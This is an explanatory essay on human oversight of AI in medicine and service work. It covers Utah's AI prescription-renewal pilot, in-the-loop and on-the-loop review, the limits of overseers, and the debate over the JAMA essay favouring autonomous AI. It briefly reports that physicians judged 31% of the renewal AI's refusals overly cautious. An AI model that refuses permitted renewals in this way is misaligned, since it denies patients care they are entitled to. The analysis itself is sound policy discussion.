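# What people should still do when AI is precise, flexible and efficient: human oversight in care and service work

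## Care and service work, and the forms of human oversight

Care and service work helps particular people, for example by diagnosing an illness, bathing someone, issuing a refund or keeping someone company. Doctors, nurses, care workers and call center agents do this work. AI systems now do parts of it too, and they match or beat trained people at some of those parts, such as making a diagnosis from a written case. Human oversight is any arrangement in which people can monitor, correct, stop or answer for what an AI system does. Doctors, engineers, philosophers and labor researchers disagree about how much oversight this work still needs, and about whether people should keep doing any of the work beyond oversight. Part of the difficulty is that a patient may want care from a person, as well as the result. Relational care is the usual name for care whose value lies partly in the relationship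 between the people giving and receiving it.

### Four settings

AI can already renew a prescription in a clinic. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to request renewals through Doctronic, a company whose software questions the patient and recommends whether to renew.

A typical use of AI in care homes is monitoring residents at night. Software connected to a bedside sensor detects when a resident is getting up or has fallen and alerts the care worker on shift, who decides whether to go to the room. The care worker still does the lifting and washing.

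A customer service AI agent reads a complaint about a parcel that never came, looks up the order and issues a refund. If it cannot settle the complaint, it transfers the conversation to a person. This transfer is called a handoff.

Replika is a companion app: the user names and shapes a character, then chats with it as a friend or partner. An AI companion is a conversational AI that people design or use for friendship, emotional support or romance. (An AI assistant is a conversational AI for tasks and information, though some of its users turn to it for support as well.)

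These uses differ in how much harm a mistake can do and in who would notice it. A company can reverse a wrong refund, but a wrong heart drug may harm a patient before anyone checks. If an AI companion gives a bad reply late at night, only the user sees it.

### Six jobs around one repeat prescription

A person can do at least six jobs alongside an AI: set its goals, approve each output, monitor it and stop it, handle the exceptions, answer for the result, and be present with the person it serves. Utah's pilot, in which an AI renews prescriptions, keeps some of these jobs and removes others. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the patient confirms that she lives in Utah, picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4. The AI may extend a prescription that a licensed provider has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may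 not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew prescriptions for controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public page on the pilot.

The state and the company set those goals and limits together. Utah officials waived the requirements that keep AI programs from handling prescriptions, and the federal drug regulator signaled that it would not intervene, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic chose the drugs and excluded injectables. Goal-setting continues after launch. The company's doctors reviewed cases in which the AI had advised against renewal and judged 31% of those decisions overly cautious. A co-founder said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company could "tune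 the system" to approve more. Someone has to decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one bad renewal, and they can't get that answer from an accuracy score.

In the pilot's opening phase, Doctronic's physicians must review and approve the AI's output for each of the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy. Seven months in, the pilot was still in that phase, although another co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that "the AI is still doing all the work".

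Monitoring is a more distant form of oversight. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company sends the state a monthly report with the number of requests its AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm to patients it learns of. Either side can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. Doing so stops the whole program, but the power to do it is of little use against a single prescription.

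Exceptions go to clinicians. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, pharmacists can tell which renewals came from the AI and may send any of them to a Doctronic physician. In Utah's sister pilot with a company named Legion, the AI must pass the patient to a human clinician at once if it detects suicidality, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The weak point of all such rules is the information they rely on. Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found nothing in Doctronic's public materials to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, though some drugs on the list need blood tests for safe use. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," Nonalgorithmic quotes them as writing. Exceptions are common. From January through September, Doctronic's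 AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests.

When a doctor wrongly renews a drug, responsibility is easy to assign because she is identifiable and licensed, answers to a board, and has an insurer. For the same mistake by an automated system, Jaiswal and colleagues, as summarized in Nonalgorithmic, divide responsibility among five parties: the company that built the software, a contract doctor who checked an earlier batch, the pharmacy, the state office that approved the pilot, and the patient, who clicked to accept the company's terms.

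The pilot is designed so that no human is present with the patient when all goes well. Alan Smith, a family doctor and the chair of the state's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that patients he sees again after six months have often had some change in their health or circumstances. In principle, better records or better questions could supply that information. Other people value the visit for its company and attention, which laboratory data would not replace. These two reasons for the visit are easily confused, but improvements in the software weaken only the first.

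### In the loop, on the loop, autonomous

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. An AI system is called autonomous here if its individual decisions take effect without a person's approval, which includes both systems with a human on the loop and systems that nobody monitors.

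Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use drug trials to illustrate two forms of oversight. A human is "in the loop" when software proposes which patients are eligible for a trial and a researcher confirms the selection. A human is "on the loop" when software processes reports of non-serious side effects and flags the ones it cannot handle. They recommend matching the form of oversight to the risk, and they add a "human in command", who keeps authority over what the system is for. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, call much the same role "human over the loop". They also use "human in the loop" for nearly any human contribution, including feedback during training, so a company that advertises a human in the loop may mean very little by it.

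Doctronic's opening phase puts a human in the loop. The AI then becomes autonomous, and accounts of the checking differ. Nonalgorithmic and Healthesystems describe doctors reviewing the next 1,000 decisions after the fact, while Fierce Healthcare reports a 10% sample. Either way, a doctor who reads the file a week later cannot stop that patient's tablets and can only improve the next renewal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which monitors results in bulk and leads to a redesign or retraining. It adds compliance oversight, the work of people who enforce rules and contracts. A program can have strong oversight of one kind and almost none of another.

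The presence of a person also affects how others feel about AI. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article by psychologists and legal scholars, reviews studies in which people are more comfortable with AI in medicine or the courts when a human takes part, and warns that a purely symbolic role can have the same effect. Patients may trust an AI diagnosis more because a doctor signed it, even if the signature made it no more accurate.

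### What an overseer needs, and a nurse with ten minutes

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what separates a real overseer from a symbolic one. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person must have in order to do that. Their answer has four parts:

- power to intervene ("causal power"): she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
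- access to the relevant knowledge ("epistemic access"): she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would avert it;
- self-control: she can decide on any of the actions open to her and follow through;
- fitting intentions: she wants to do what the role is for.

All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

A nurse on a hospital ward might have ten minutes for each patient. Software reads each patient's chart and recommends whether to carry on as before or call a doctor. The nurse is allowed to overrule it.

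Her power to phone the doctor on call is inadequate if the doctor responds only to alerts that the software has raised. Her freedom to disagree is then what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, because using it changes nothing.

The ten minutes mainly limit her knowledge. To judge the recommendation, she has to know what the software took into account and compare it with the patient in front of her, but she also has to fit in the medicines, the dressing and the patient's questions. If a proper check takes four minutes, she can do one for every patient and lose two-fifths of her time with them, or she can check some and approve the rest unchecked. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, put experts in a similar position. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or a little under 15 seconds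 per answer. They often tried to go through every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Her self-control weakens when she is exhausted or bored. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job watching self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. She presumably intends to keep her patients safe, but if the ward manager counts late rounds, or if every override requires a written report, she also has a reason to agree with the machine that is unrelated to the patient.

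This nurse probably has the right intentions and perhaps enough power, but she lacks the knowledge she needs for part of her list. Having fewer patients might fix that, as might a tool that picks out the few recommendations most worth checking in her four minutes, but a memo telling her to stay vigilant would not.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if they have power, knowledge and self-control, so a nurse who lacks one of these for a given patient is not responsible for a miss, even if she signed the form. People placed in such a role seem to sense this. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than overseers with a meaningful choice.

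### Two opposite errors

Even an overseer with time and authority can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when one knows it is more accurate. Automation bias becomes more likely as the machine improves, because checking a system that is nearly always right rarely finds an error, and people become careless after a long run without bad consequences.

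Simple arithmetic shows why reviewers have trouble avoiding both too much and too little trust in an AI. In an example from In-Mind, a medical AI is right for 90 patients in 100, and doctors are right for 80. A reviewer who accepts every AI answer ends with 90 correct decisions, the same as the AI alone. If a more suspicious reviewer corrects 5 of the 10 errors but also spoils 9 of the 90 correct answers, she ends with 86. Because the AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one, even a low rate of mistaken overrides can outweigh a high rate of corrections. General advice to trust the AI more or less only trades one error for the other, so reviewers need to be able to tell its correct answers from its errors.

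It is often hard to tell from outside whether a reviewer trusts an AI too much or too little. In the first five months of the Utah pilot, Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended and asked for more information on the others. In most of those other cases, a second physician thought the request was unnecessary. The first doctors may have been too suspicious, or the second ones too trusting. Agreement rates do not show which, because they compare one judgment with another and do not measure what happened to the patient.

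### Accountability and liability

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. The same person often carries both, but Utah has separated them in its agreement with Doctronic. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company so long as it keeps to its contract. Licensing boards rely heavily on those laws to hold human doctors accountable. The state left liability unchanged. Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, injured patients keep every legal remedy, and Doctronic must shield the state offices involved from claims arising from its work. Patients may still find those remedies hard to use, since Jaiswal and colleagues report that the company's terms of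 service cap damages and require individual arbitration. A person can also be held accountable without having to pay, as when a hospital's insurer pays the family and the nurse alone has to explain herself at a hearing.

### Where the four positions part

Supporters of letting AI work without human review argue that once a system is more accurate than the people checking it, the check mostly adds delay, cost and new mistakes. Others argue that a trained, licensed professional must judge each consequential decision and take responsibility for it. The American College of Physicians takes this position on Utah, objecting to any AI that renews prescriptions without a physician's review at the time. A third group argues that some care loses part of its worth when no person gives it, however good the machine is. Critics of human review argue that the reviewer often serves as what the anthropologist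 Madeleine Elish named a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when an automated system the reviewer barely controlled fails.

Measurement can inform some of this disagreement. If reviewers reliably improve results, the case for dropping them weakens. If they do not, the case for keeping a professional in charge has to rest on having someone answerable for the results. Neither finding would sway people who value a human visitor for her own sake. They care more about what people gain or lose when they confide in a machine. Critics of review ask who pays and who explains when something goes wrong, and whether that person could have prevented it. The camps also divide over money, because a rule that everyone may see a person means little to patients and customers who cannot afford to reach one, and they may benefit most from a four-dollar renewal.

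## The case for letting AI work without a human reviewer

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published a much-disputed case for removing the reviewer, an essay titled *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* The essay argues that AI alone will give better care than doctors aided by AI wherever the work is mainly thinking. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, where Emanuel teaches; Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist; and Khosla's son Neal, who runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online. They were answering, among others, the physician Robert Wachter, who predicts in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors aided by AI will give the best care and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

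### The argument, premise by premise

Their first premise is that AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed doctors at five cognitive tasks:

- getting medically relevant information from the patient;
- listing the conditions that could explain it (a differential diagnosis);
- choosing tests;
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines;
- managing chronic diseases.

*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), an epocrates synopsis for clinicians, reports an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

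The second premise is that the gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill. The claim that AI is improving quickly is easy to support. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested many models on the same hard cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o diagnosed 49% of them, and the company's later model o3 diagnosed 79%.

The argument depends most on its third premise, that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, a person who steps in to correct it makes the results worse. The authors base this on experiments that compare AI, people and the two combined. Emanuel told the journalist Ron Southwick in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it can also introduce errors. As AI improves, it takes fewer mistaken overrides to outweigh a reviewer's corrections. At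 99.9% accuracy, AI makes about one error in 1,000 cases, so two mistaken overrides would outweigh correcting that error.

They therefore forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for cognitive tasks "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", as quoted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). They want doctors and policymakers to start preparing now.

The third premise does not yet apply to a system that merely rivals doctors, because such a system is not consistently better than they are. The argument therefore depends on the forecast that AI will improve. Moving from "ready" to "allowed" also requires the value judgment that patients should receive whichever care gives the best results on these tasks. Someone could accept every factual claim in the essay and still want a doctor to be accountable for the decision.

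### How AI alone came out ahead

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, produced the widest margins. In the version Nori and colleagues describe, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The researchers tested the system on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects cases for difficulty and teaching value. Each test began with two or three sentences about the patient. The panel then had to ask questions and order tests from a "gatekeeper", a second model that held the case file and released findings only on request. If the panel ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result. A third model graded the final diagnosis.

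One patient in the set was in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitizer. The o3 model by itself focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. When the same model played the panel, it asked whether the patient had swallowed any sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

In that 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalist doctors, who averaged 20% accuracy without search engines or any other outside resource. The researchers banned these resources because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer, but doctors look things up in practice.

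The version that *Science* published in October 2026 addresses this complaint. Doctors with textbooks and online references got 36% of the hard cases right, compared with 22% for doctors without them and 83% for MAI-DxO, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The references closed less than a quarter of the gap. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Microsoft drew that set from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency department records, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The cases therefore come from real patients, but nobody in the study examined or treated one.

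The study compared the system with individual generalists, although a hospital would send most of the hard cases to specialists or a team. Nori and colleagues ask which comparison is fair. The journal cases also include no healthy patients, so the researchers could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, came closer to ordinary practice. They used the records of patients admitted to the hospital through a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model and two specialists in internal medicine each read the same text and, using nothing else, listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written them. When asked to guess, they mostly said they couldn't tell.

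Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* describes the version of the study that *Science* published in April 2026, which covered 76 patients. At triage, the AI gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 50% and 55% for the two doctors. When the records contained more detail, the AI reached 82% and the doctors 70% to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance.

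These margins are much smaller than Microsoft's, and the setup removed some of what doctors are good at, since neither side could see how ill the patient looked. The fuller records also included the treating doctors' histories, examinations and reasoning, so by then the AI was partly reading other doctors' work. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency decisions are often more about where a patient should go and what to do at once than about the exact diagnosis. Arjun Manrai, one of the lead researchers, told Harvard Magazine (*AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*) that the findings do not mean AI replaces doctors, and called for clinical trials.

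Neither study had an AI interview a patient, the first of the five tasks. For that, Emanuel and his co-authors turn to AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google system that chats with patients by text. Expert doctors compared AMIE with primary care doctors in 159 simulated consultations. They rated AMIE favorably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint and 85% of the time for taking a medical history, compared with 50% for the doctors on both, Medical Economics reports in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). AMIE also prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and the doctors in 37%, according to epocrates. However, the patients were actors. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) also notes, in a survey of such comparisons, that the doctors had to use an unfamiliar text chat and had no chart to review.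 Typing may put doctors who normally listen to and examine patients at a disadvantage that a language model doesn't have.

At least one trial with real patients has tested AI in managing chronic disease. Medical Economics reports that people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose doctors adjusted it. Insulin dosing is a good candidate for autonomy because the target is a number that patients can measure at home, whereas most of a family doctor's daily work is less clear-cut.

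### When the alternative is no doctor

Another argument for autonomy is access to care, and it holds even if AI is no better than a clinician. Many patients live far from a doctor, can't pay for one or would wait months for an appointment, so their realistic alternative to AI is no clinician at all. Nori and colleagues suggest that AI could improve accuracy, especially for clinicians in remote and under-resourced places, and that wider access to such systems could ease the effects of staff shortages. Their model costs about 15 cents a case to run, compared with their figure of $300 for a visit to a doctor.

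For a patient with no doctor, an AI that is somewhat worse than a good physician may still be far better than guessing. Requiring a doctor to approve every output would recreate the shortage. If each review takes five minutes, one doctor can clear only 96 cases in an eight-hour day, however many the AI could handle. This is a reason not to keep a human "in the loop", approving each output, but a doctor could still be "on the loop", monitoring the system and stepping in when needed.

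The case for letting AI work without a human reviewer is weaker where patients also lack access to tests and follow-up care. MAI-DxO relied on ordering tests to reach its diagnoses, and even the budget version that got 80% of the hard cases right in 2025 ran up about $2,400 in costs per patient. A village clinic without a scanner cannot follow advice to order a scan, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to account for which tests are available. False alarms also do more harm where follow-up care is scarce, and the researchers could not count them.

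The access argument also gives no reason for a hospital full of doctors to stop reviewing AI's work. It is compatible with Wachter's view that AI-only care will be the economy class, because such care is still a gain for someone who would otherwise get none. The *JAMA* essay makes the bolder claim that patients who can choose will be better off with AI alone.

### The chess analogy

Emanuel and his co-authors use chess to show where they think medicine is heading. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the last win by an unaided person over an unaided computer came in 2005. For some years a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, because the person supplied something the machine lacked. By 2017 AI alone had passed even the best mixed teams, according to Medical Economics, and the human partner was mostly adding mistakes.

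Chess shows that AI plus an expert can stop being better than AI alone, but it is a weaker guide to when that might happen in medicine. After a computer beat the chess champion, up to twenty years passed before human partners became useless, and for at least part of that time a human and a computer together were the best player available. AI is moving faster now, so the period when doctors improve on AI alone may be short, but the chess record alone gives no reason to expect it to end by 2030.

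The comparison fails more seriously on information. Both players see the whole board as it is, while a patient's record can be incomplete or false. A comment on the oncologist Vinay Prasad's post about the essay describes a live medical record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. The commenter argues that in nearly every study, an expert had assembled and checked the case before the AI received it, so a doctor in the study had nothing to correct. Much of the work in a clinic is finding out what is true about the patient.

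Every chess game also ends in a result, so nobody has to argue about whether the computer is better. Emanuel told Southwick that "we don't have a good handle" on how often doctors misdiagnose patients, so medicine lacks a reliable measure of even doctors' performance. And chess players all want to win, whereas two patients with the same cancer may want different things from treatment.

People can find the chess parallel apt and still want a human reviewer. KevinMD's *The parallel evolution of computer chess and AI in health care* (2025) drew on the same history a year earlier and held that doctors must remain the final arbiters and sign off on treatment.

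### Objections and replies

Most of the criticism concerns the evidence. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies behind the essay were not done in real-world medicine, so its claim "remains unproven". John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, complained that some were simulations without the blinding expected of good medical trials, and that a few contradict the essay's conclusion, as IT之家 recounts in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026).

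The authors concede much of this and list the shortage of real encounters among their caveats. Emanuel blames the scarcity of trials on the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment. He is partly right, but the lack of rules excuses less than he suggests, because researchers can test an AI on real patients without letting it act. Microsoft plans to do this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients would talk to MAI-DxO while doctors assess them independently, according to EconoTimes.

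The sharpest exchange was over whether AI can get the facts from a patient. Wachter agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone gives it a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he doubts that ordinary patients can supply those facts, and cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less well when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), which Wachter posted on his own site, Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in the study were describing someone else's illness. One participant read that the patient had the worst headache of their life, but told the AI about a "bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that a person in that much pain would have said so.

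That criticism of the Oxford study is fair, but it also applies to the evidence its critics offer instead. AMIE's patients were actors who were also describing illnesses they did not have.

Their other example is stronger because it used 461 real visits. The AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor who could view the recommendation then saw the patient. The AI's recommendations received higher ratings than the doctors' decisions. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticizes what appears to be the same study because the patients had simple problems, mainly respiratory and urinary, and the doctors who rated the decisions were not blinded. The AI was also too unsure to recommend anything in 21% of cases. Declining to answer may well be good behavior in a medical AI, but it means that the system behind the best real-world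 evidence for autonomy still needed a clinician for about one patient in five.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that the studies in the essay mostly score processes, such as taking a history, picking a test or naming a disease. Better data of the same kind would not satisfy him. He draws on the long effort to improve hospital quality, which measured the structures, processes and outcomes of care. Hospitals learned that they could improve a measurable process, such as following a guideline, without patients doing any better. He also cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the paperwork on diagnosis and treatment but not the rate of treatment failure.

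Emanuel partly concedes Ranji's objection by calling for real-world studies. The objection is weakest for urgent diagnosis, where getting it right directly affects the outcome. Someone with a blood clot in the lung needs the right diagnosis before anything else can help. The objection is strongest for the slow management of chronic disease, where the AI's advice is only one of many things that decide how the patient fares. A correct diagnosis of high blood pressure does little for a patient who never takes the tablets.

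Critics also point out how old the tested models are. The authors set aside a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But as epocrates observes, newer models have also replaced the ones behind the authors' favorable results. Treating the two cases differently is partly justified, because if an old model beats doctors, a better one probably will too, whereas an old model's loss tells us little about its successor. But if each new model is a reason to dismiss the last one's bad results, almost no study can count against the forecast by the time it is published.

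The authors accept that physical work is a limit. Surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy combine judgment with handwork that robots cannot yet do alone, so a clinician stays in the room however capable the software is. Emanuel adds that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a cyberattack or power cut shuts down the computers. He does not explain how those doctors would keep their skills if AI did the work the rest of the time.

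Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, the company his son runs, and both companies would gain if regulators let AI practice alone. Prasad doesn't deny the conflict but thinks the outrage is selective, since by his account most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. He would accept a rebuttal by someone without conflicts if the journal did the same for every such essay. A financial interest is a reason to look closely at the choice of studies, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Microsoft and Google also have a financial interest in the evidence, since they tested their own systems. Even the study by Brodeur and colleagues, which found the smallest margins, has a Microsoft scientist as a co-author.

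Wachter's remaining objection is that doctors do more than diagnose and prescribe. He compares them to a hotel doorman, whose other services the hotel may notice only after replacing him with an automatic door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and between 15% and 35% of older people living at home receive drugs that specialists consider unsuitable for their age. If involving a doctor makes care less accurate, the doctor's other services have to outweigh the harm from the added errors. Prasad suggests that patients might not have to choose between accuracy and those services. He imagines Emanuel and Baker-Butler proposing that AI make the medical decisions while a local nurse, picked for her bedside manner, visits the patient at home.

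## The case for keeping a professional in charge

The American Medical Association disagrees with Emanuel and his co-authors. It holds that AI may inform a medical decision but that a physician should keep control of it. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, agrees. Robert Wachter also thinks AI works best in the hands of a doctor, though he would let it handle much routine care alone.

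### How much control each of them wants

The fullest statement of the position is the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework that came out in August, in the same week as the *JAMA* essay. The AMA names five responsibilities that it expects to endure however capable the technology becomes:

- preserving trust through human connection, including empathy and shared decisions;
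- exercising clinical judgment, which means weighing evidence, risks and uncertainty for a particular patient and being accountable for the decision;
- leading changes in medical practice, including which work goes to doctors, other staff, patients or technology;
- guiding the responsible use of technology, and intervening when it fails a patient;
- advancing the profession, by training new doctors and preserving expertise that does not depend on AI.

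The AMA writes that its objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today", and it never asks in the framework for a doctor to approve each AI output. Its delegates had adopted a stricter policy two months earlier, which describes AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker", and calls for physician oversight whenever anyone uses it in patient care.

The delegates were most specific about insurers. They opposed letting AI replace a physician's review when a health plan decides whether to cover a treatment, and they want plans to disclose the clinical logic and data behind a refusal. According to the AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the association's human-in-the-loop policy gives a physician the final decision on coverage. The case for having a physician approve each decision is clear here, because an insurer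 saves money when its software denies coverage.

In October the AMA followed with a framework for "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks of several steps by itself. Such AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA*, a report for *Becker's Hospital Review*. If AI can earn authority, a rule that it must never decide alone looks temporary, and the AMA may be moving away from that rule.

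The American College of Physicians is stricter, since its demand in Utah would keep a human in the loop for every prescription.

Wachter is the most willing of the three to let patients get some care without a doctor. He told Health Populi, a health care blog, that medicine should not insist on "a doctor for everything". If AI can correctly diagnose high blood pressure or a urinary tract infection, and the drug is safe, he sees no reason to require a doctor's visit to get it. He would keep doctors for complex and emotionally difficult problems. He bases his view partly on doctors' workload, citing a study in which a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day to deliver all the recommended preventive care, before seeing anyone who was sick.

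There is good evidence that AI helps doctors. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) reports that in the largest randomized trial in medical AI, which covered more than 100,000 women having mammograms, radiologists with AI support found about 30% more breast cancers than those without it. But because the trial compared radiologists with and without AI, it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. The case for keeping a doctor in charge therefore has to rest on something else that doctors contribute.

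### Facts that are not in the record

A doctor may notice that a patient looks much worse than she did last month, or know that she stopped taking her tablets when her husband died. Either fact may be missing from the file the AI reads.

Doctors also judge which facts matter. Wachter gives the example of an 82-year-old man with leukemia who has a fever, a swollen leg, an abnormal chest X-ray and a poor result on a kidney test. A doctor who gives an AI that description has already done much of the diagnostic work by selecting those facts. The patient might have a hundred facts to offer and no reason to know which five are important.

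The strength of this argument depends on the contact between the doctor and the patient. A family doctor of ten years has this kind of knowledge, while a physician at a remote company who approves renewals from the same answers and records the AI used does not, though both are licensed. Many patients have no doctor who knows them well. Topol, who does not oppose human doctors, describes a typical visit as a few minutes long, with little eye contact and often a very limited physical examination.

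Software can also recover some of the missing facts. Wachter expects AI for patients to become more "doctor-like", so that someone who reports a headache is asked about fever, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light before getting any diagnosis. Better questions would not reveal how ill a person looks or what the patient has decided to hide. These limits are a stronger reason for a clinician to see patients from time to time than to approve what the AI recommends between visits.

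### The patient's aims

Suppose an 84-year-old woman takes tablets that lower her risk of a stroke but make her dizzy when she gardens. Guidelines may recommend the tablets even if she would rather garden without the dizziness. The AMA's framework makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect a patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios in response to the *JAMA* essay that he didn't think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine.

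A doctor has no special authority over the aims of treatment, which belong to the patient. Her job is to draw out those aims and explain what the patient would give up with each choice, and AI can do some of this too. Topol cites a review of 15 studies comparing text messages from chatbots and clinicians, and in all but two, patients found the chatbots more empathetic. Typed replies from busy clinicians are a poor guide to how they talk to patients in person, but the result makes it hard to assume that doctors are the better listeners.

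A better argument is that an AI adviser may not serve the patient's interests. Wachter told Tradeoffs, a health policy podcast, that AI might point him to a $2,000 cancer drug that works as well as a $20,000 one. He could also imagine his health system earning more from the expensive drug and using an AI that pushed him toward it. A doctor with a duty to the patient can refuse, although the same health system pays her salary. But she can protect the patient from that push only if she can see why the AI recommended the drug, which may be why the AMA's delegates also asked for standards on explaining and sourcing AI advice.

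### What 1,237 people wanted

The best-known figure on what patients want comes from a survey by the World Endoscopy Organization, an international body for doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera. Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues (2026), in *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, report that 92.3% of patients wanted oversight by the endoscopist. These patients had agreed with a narrower statement, that even when AI assists during the procedure, for example by highlighting possible growths on the screen, "the physician should always remain responsible for the decision". More than 71% agreed strongly, and only 18 people disagreed.

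Most of the 1,237 respondents were not patients in the usual sense. The researchers recruited them in July and August 2023 through Prolific, an online survey platform, with more than 200 from each of six continents. Just over half were 30 or younger, and only a quarter had ever undergone an endoscopy. The current and former gastroenterology patients among them answered much as the others did. The questions were in English, and no patients helped write them.

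The same survey suggests that people valued more than accuracy in a doctor, so better AI might not change their minds about who should be in charge. In the survey, 344 people agreed that AI could be better at endoscopic diagnosis than an experienced endoscopist. Only 95 people in the whole sample did not agree that the physician should remain responsible, so at least 249 of those 344 wanted a responsible physician even though they thought the AI could be better.

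It is less clear whether by "responsible" they meant that the doctor makes the decision or that she answers for it afterward. When asked who should be liable for an error, 45% chose the endoscopist, 32% the hospital and 18% the manufacturer.

The survey didn't include a question about an AI that acts alone. An endoscopist is also already in the room, holding the instrument, so her oversight adds nothing to the bill. Wachter asks the harder question of what patients would choose if the doctor cost $500 and the AI was free, or if the doctor had no appointment for a month and the AI was available now. A survey without these trade-offs can't measure how much money or time people would give up for oversight, even if it shows that they like it.

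### Licenses and discipline

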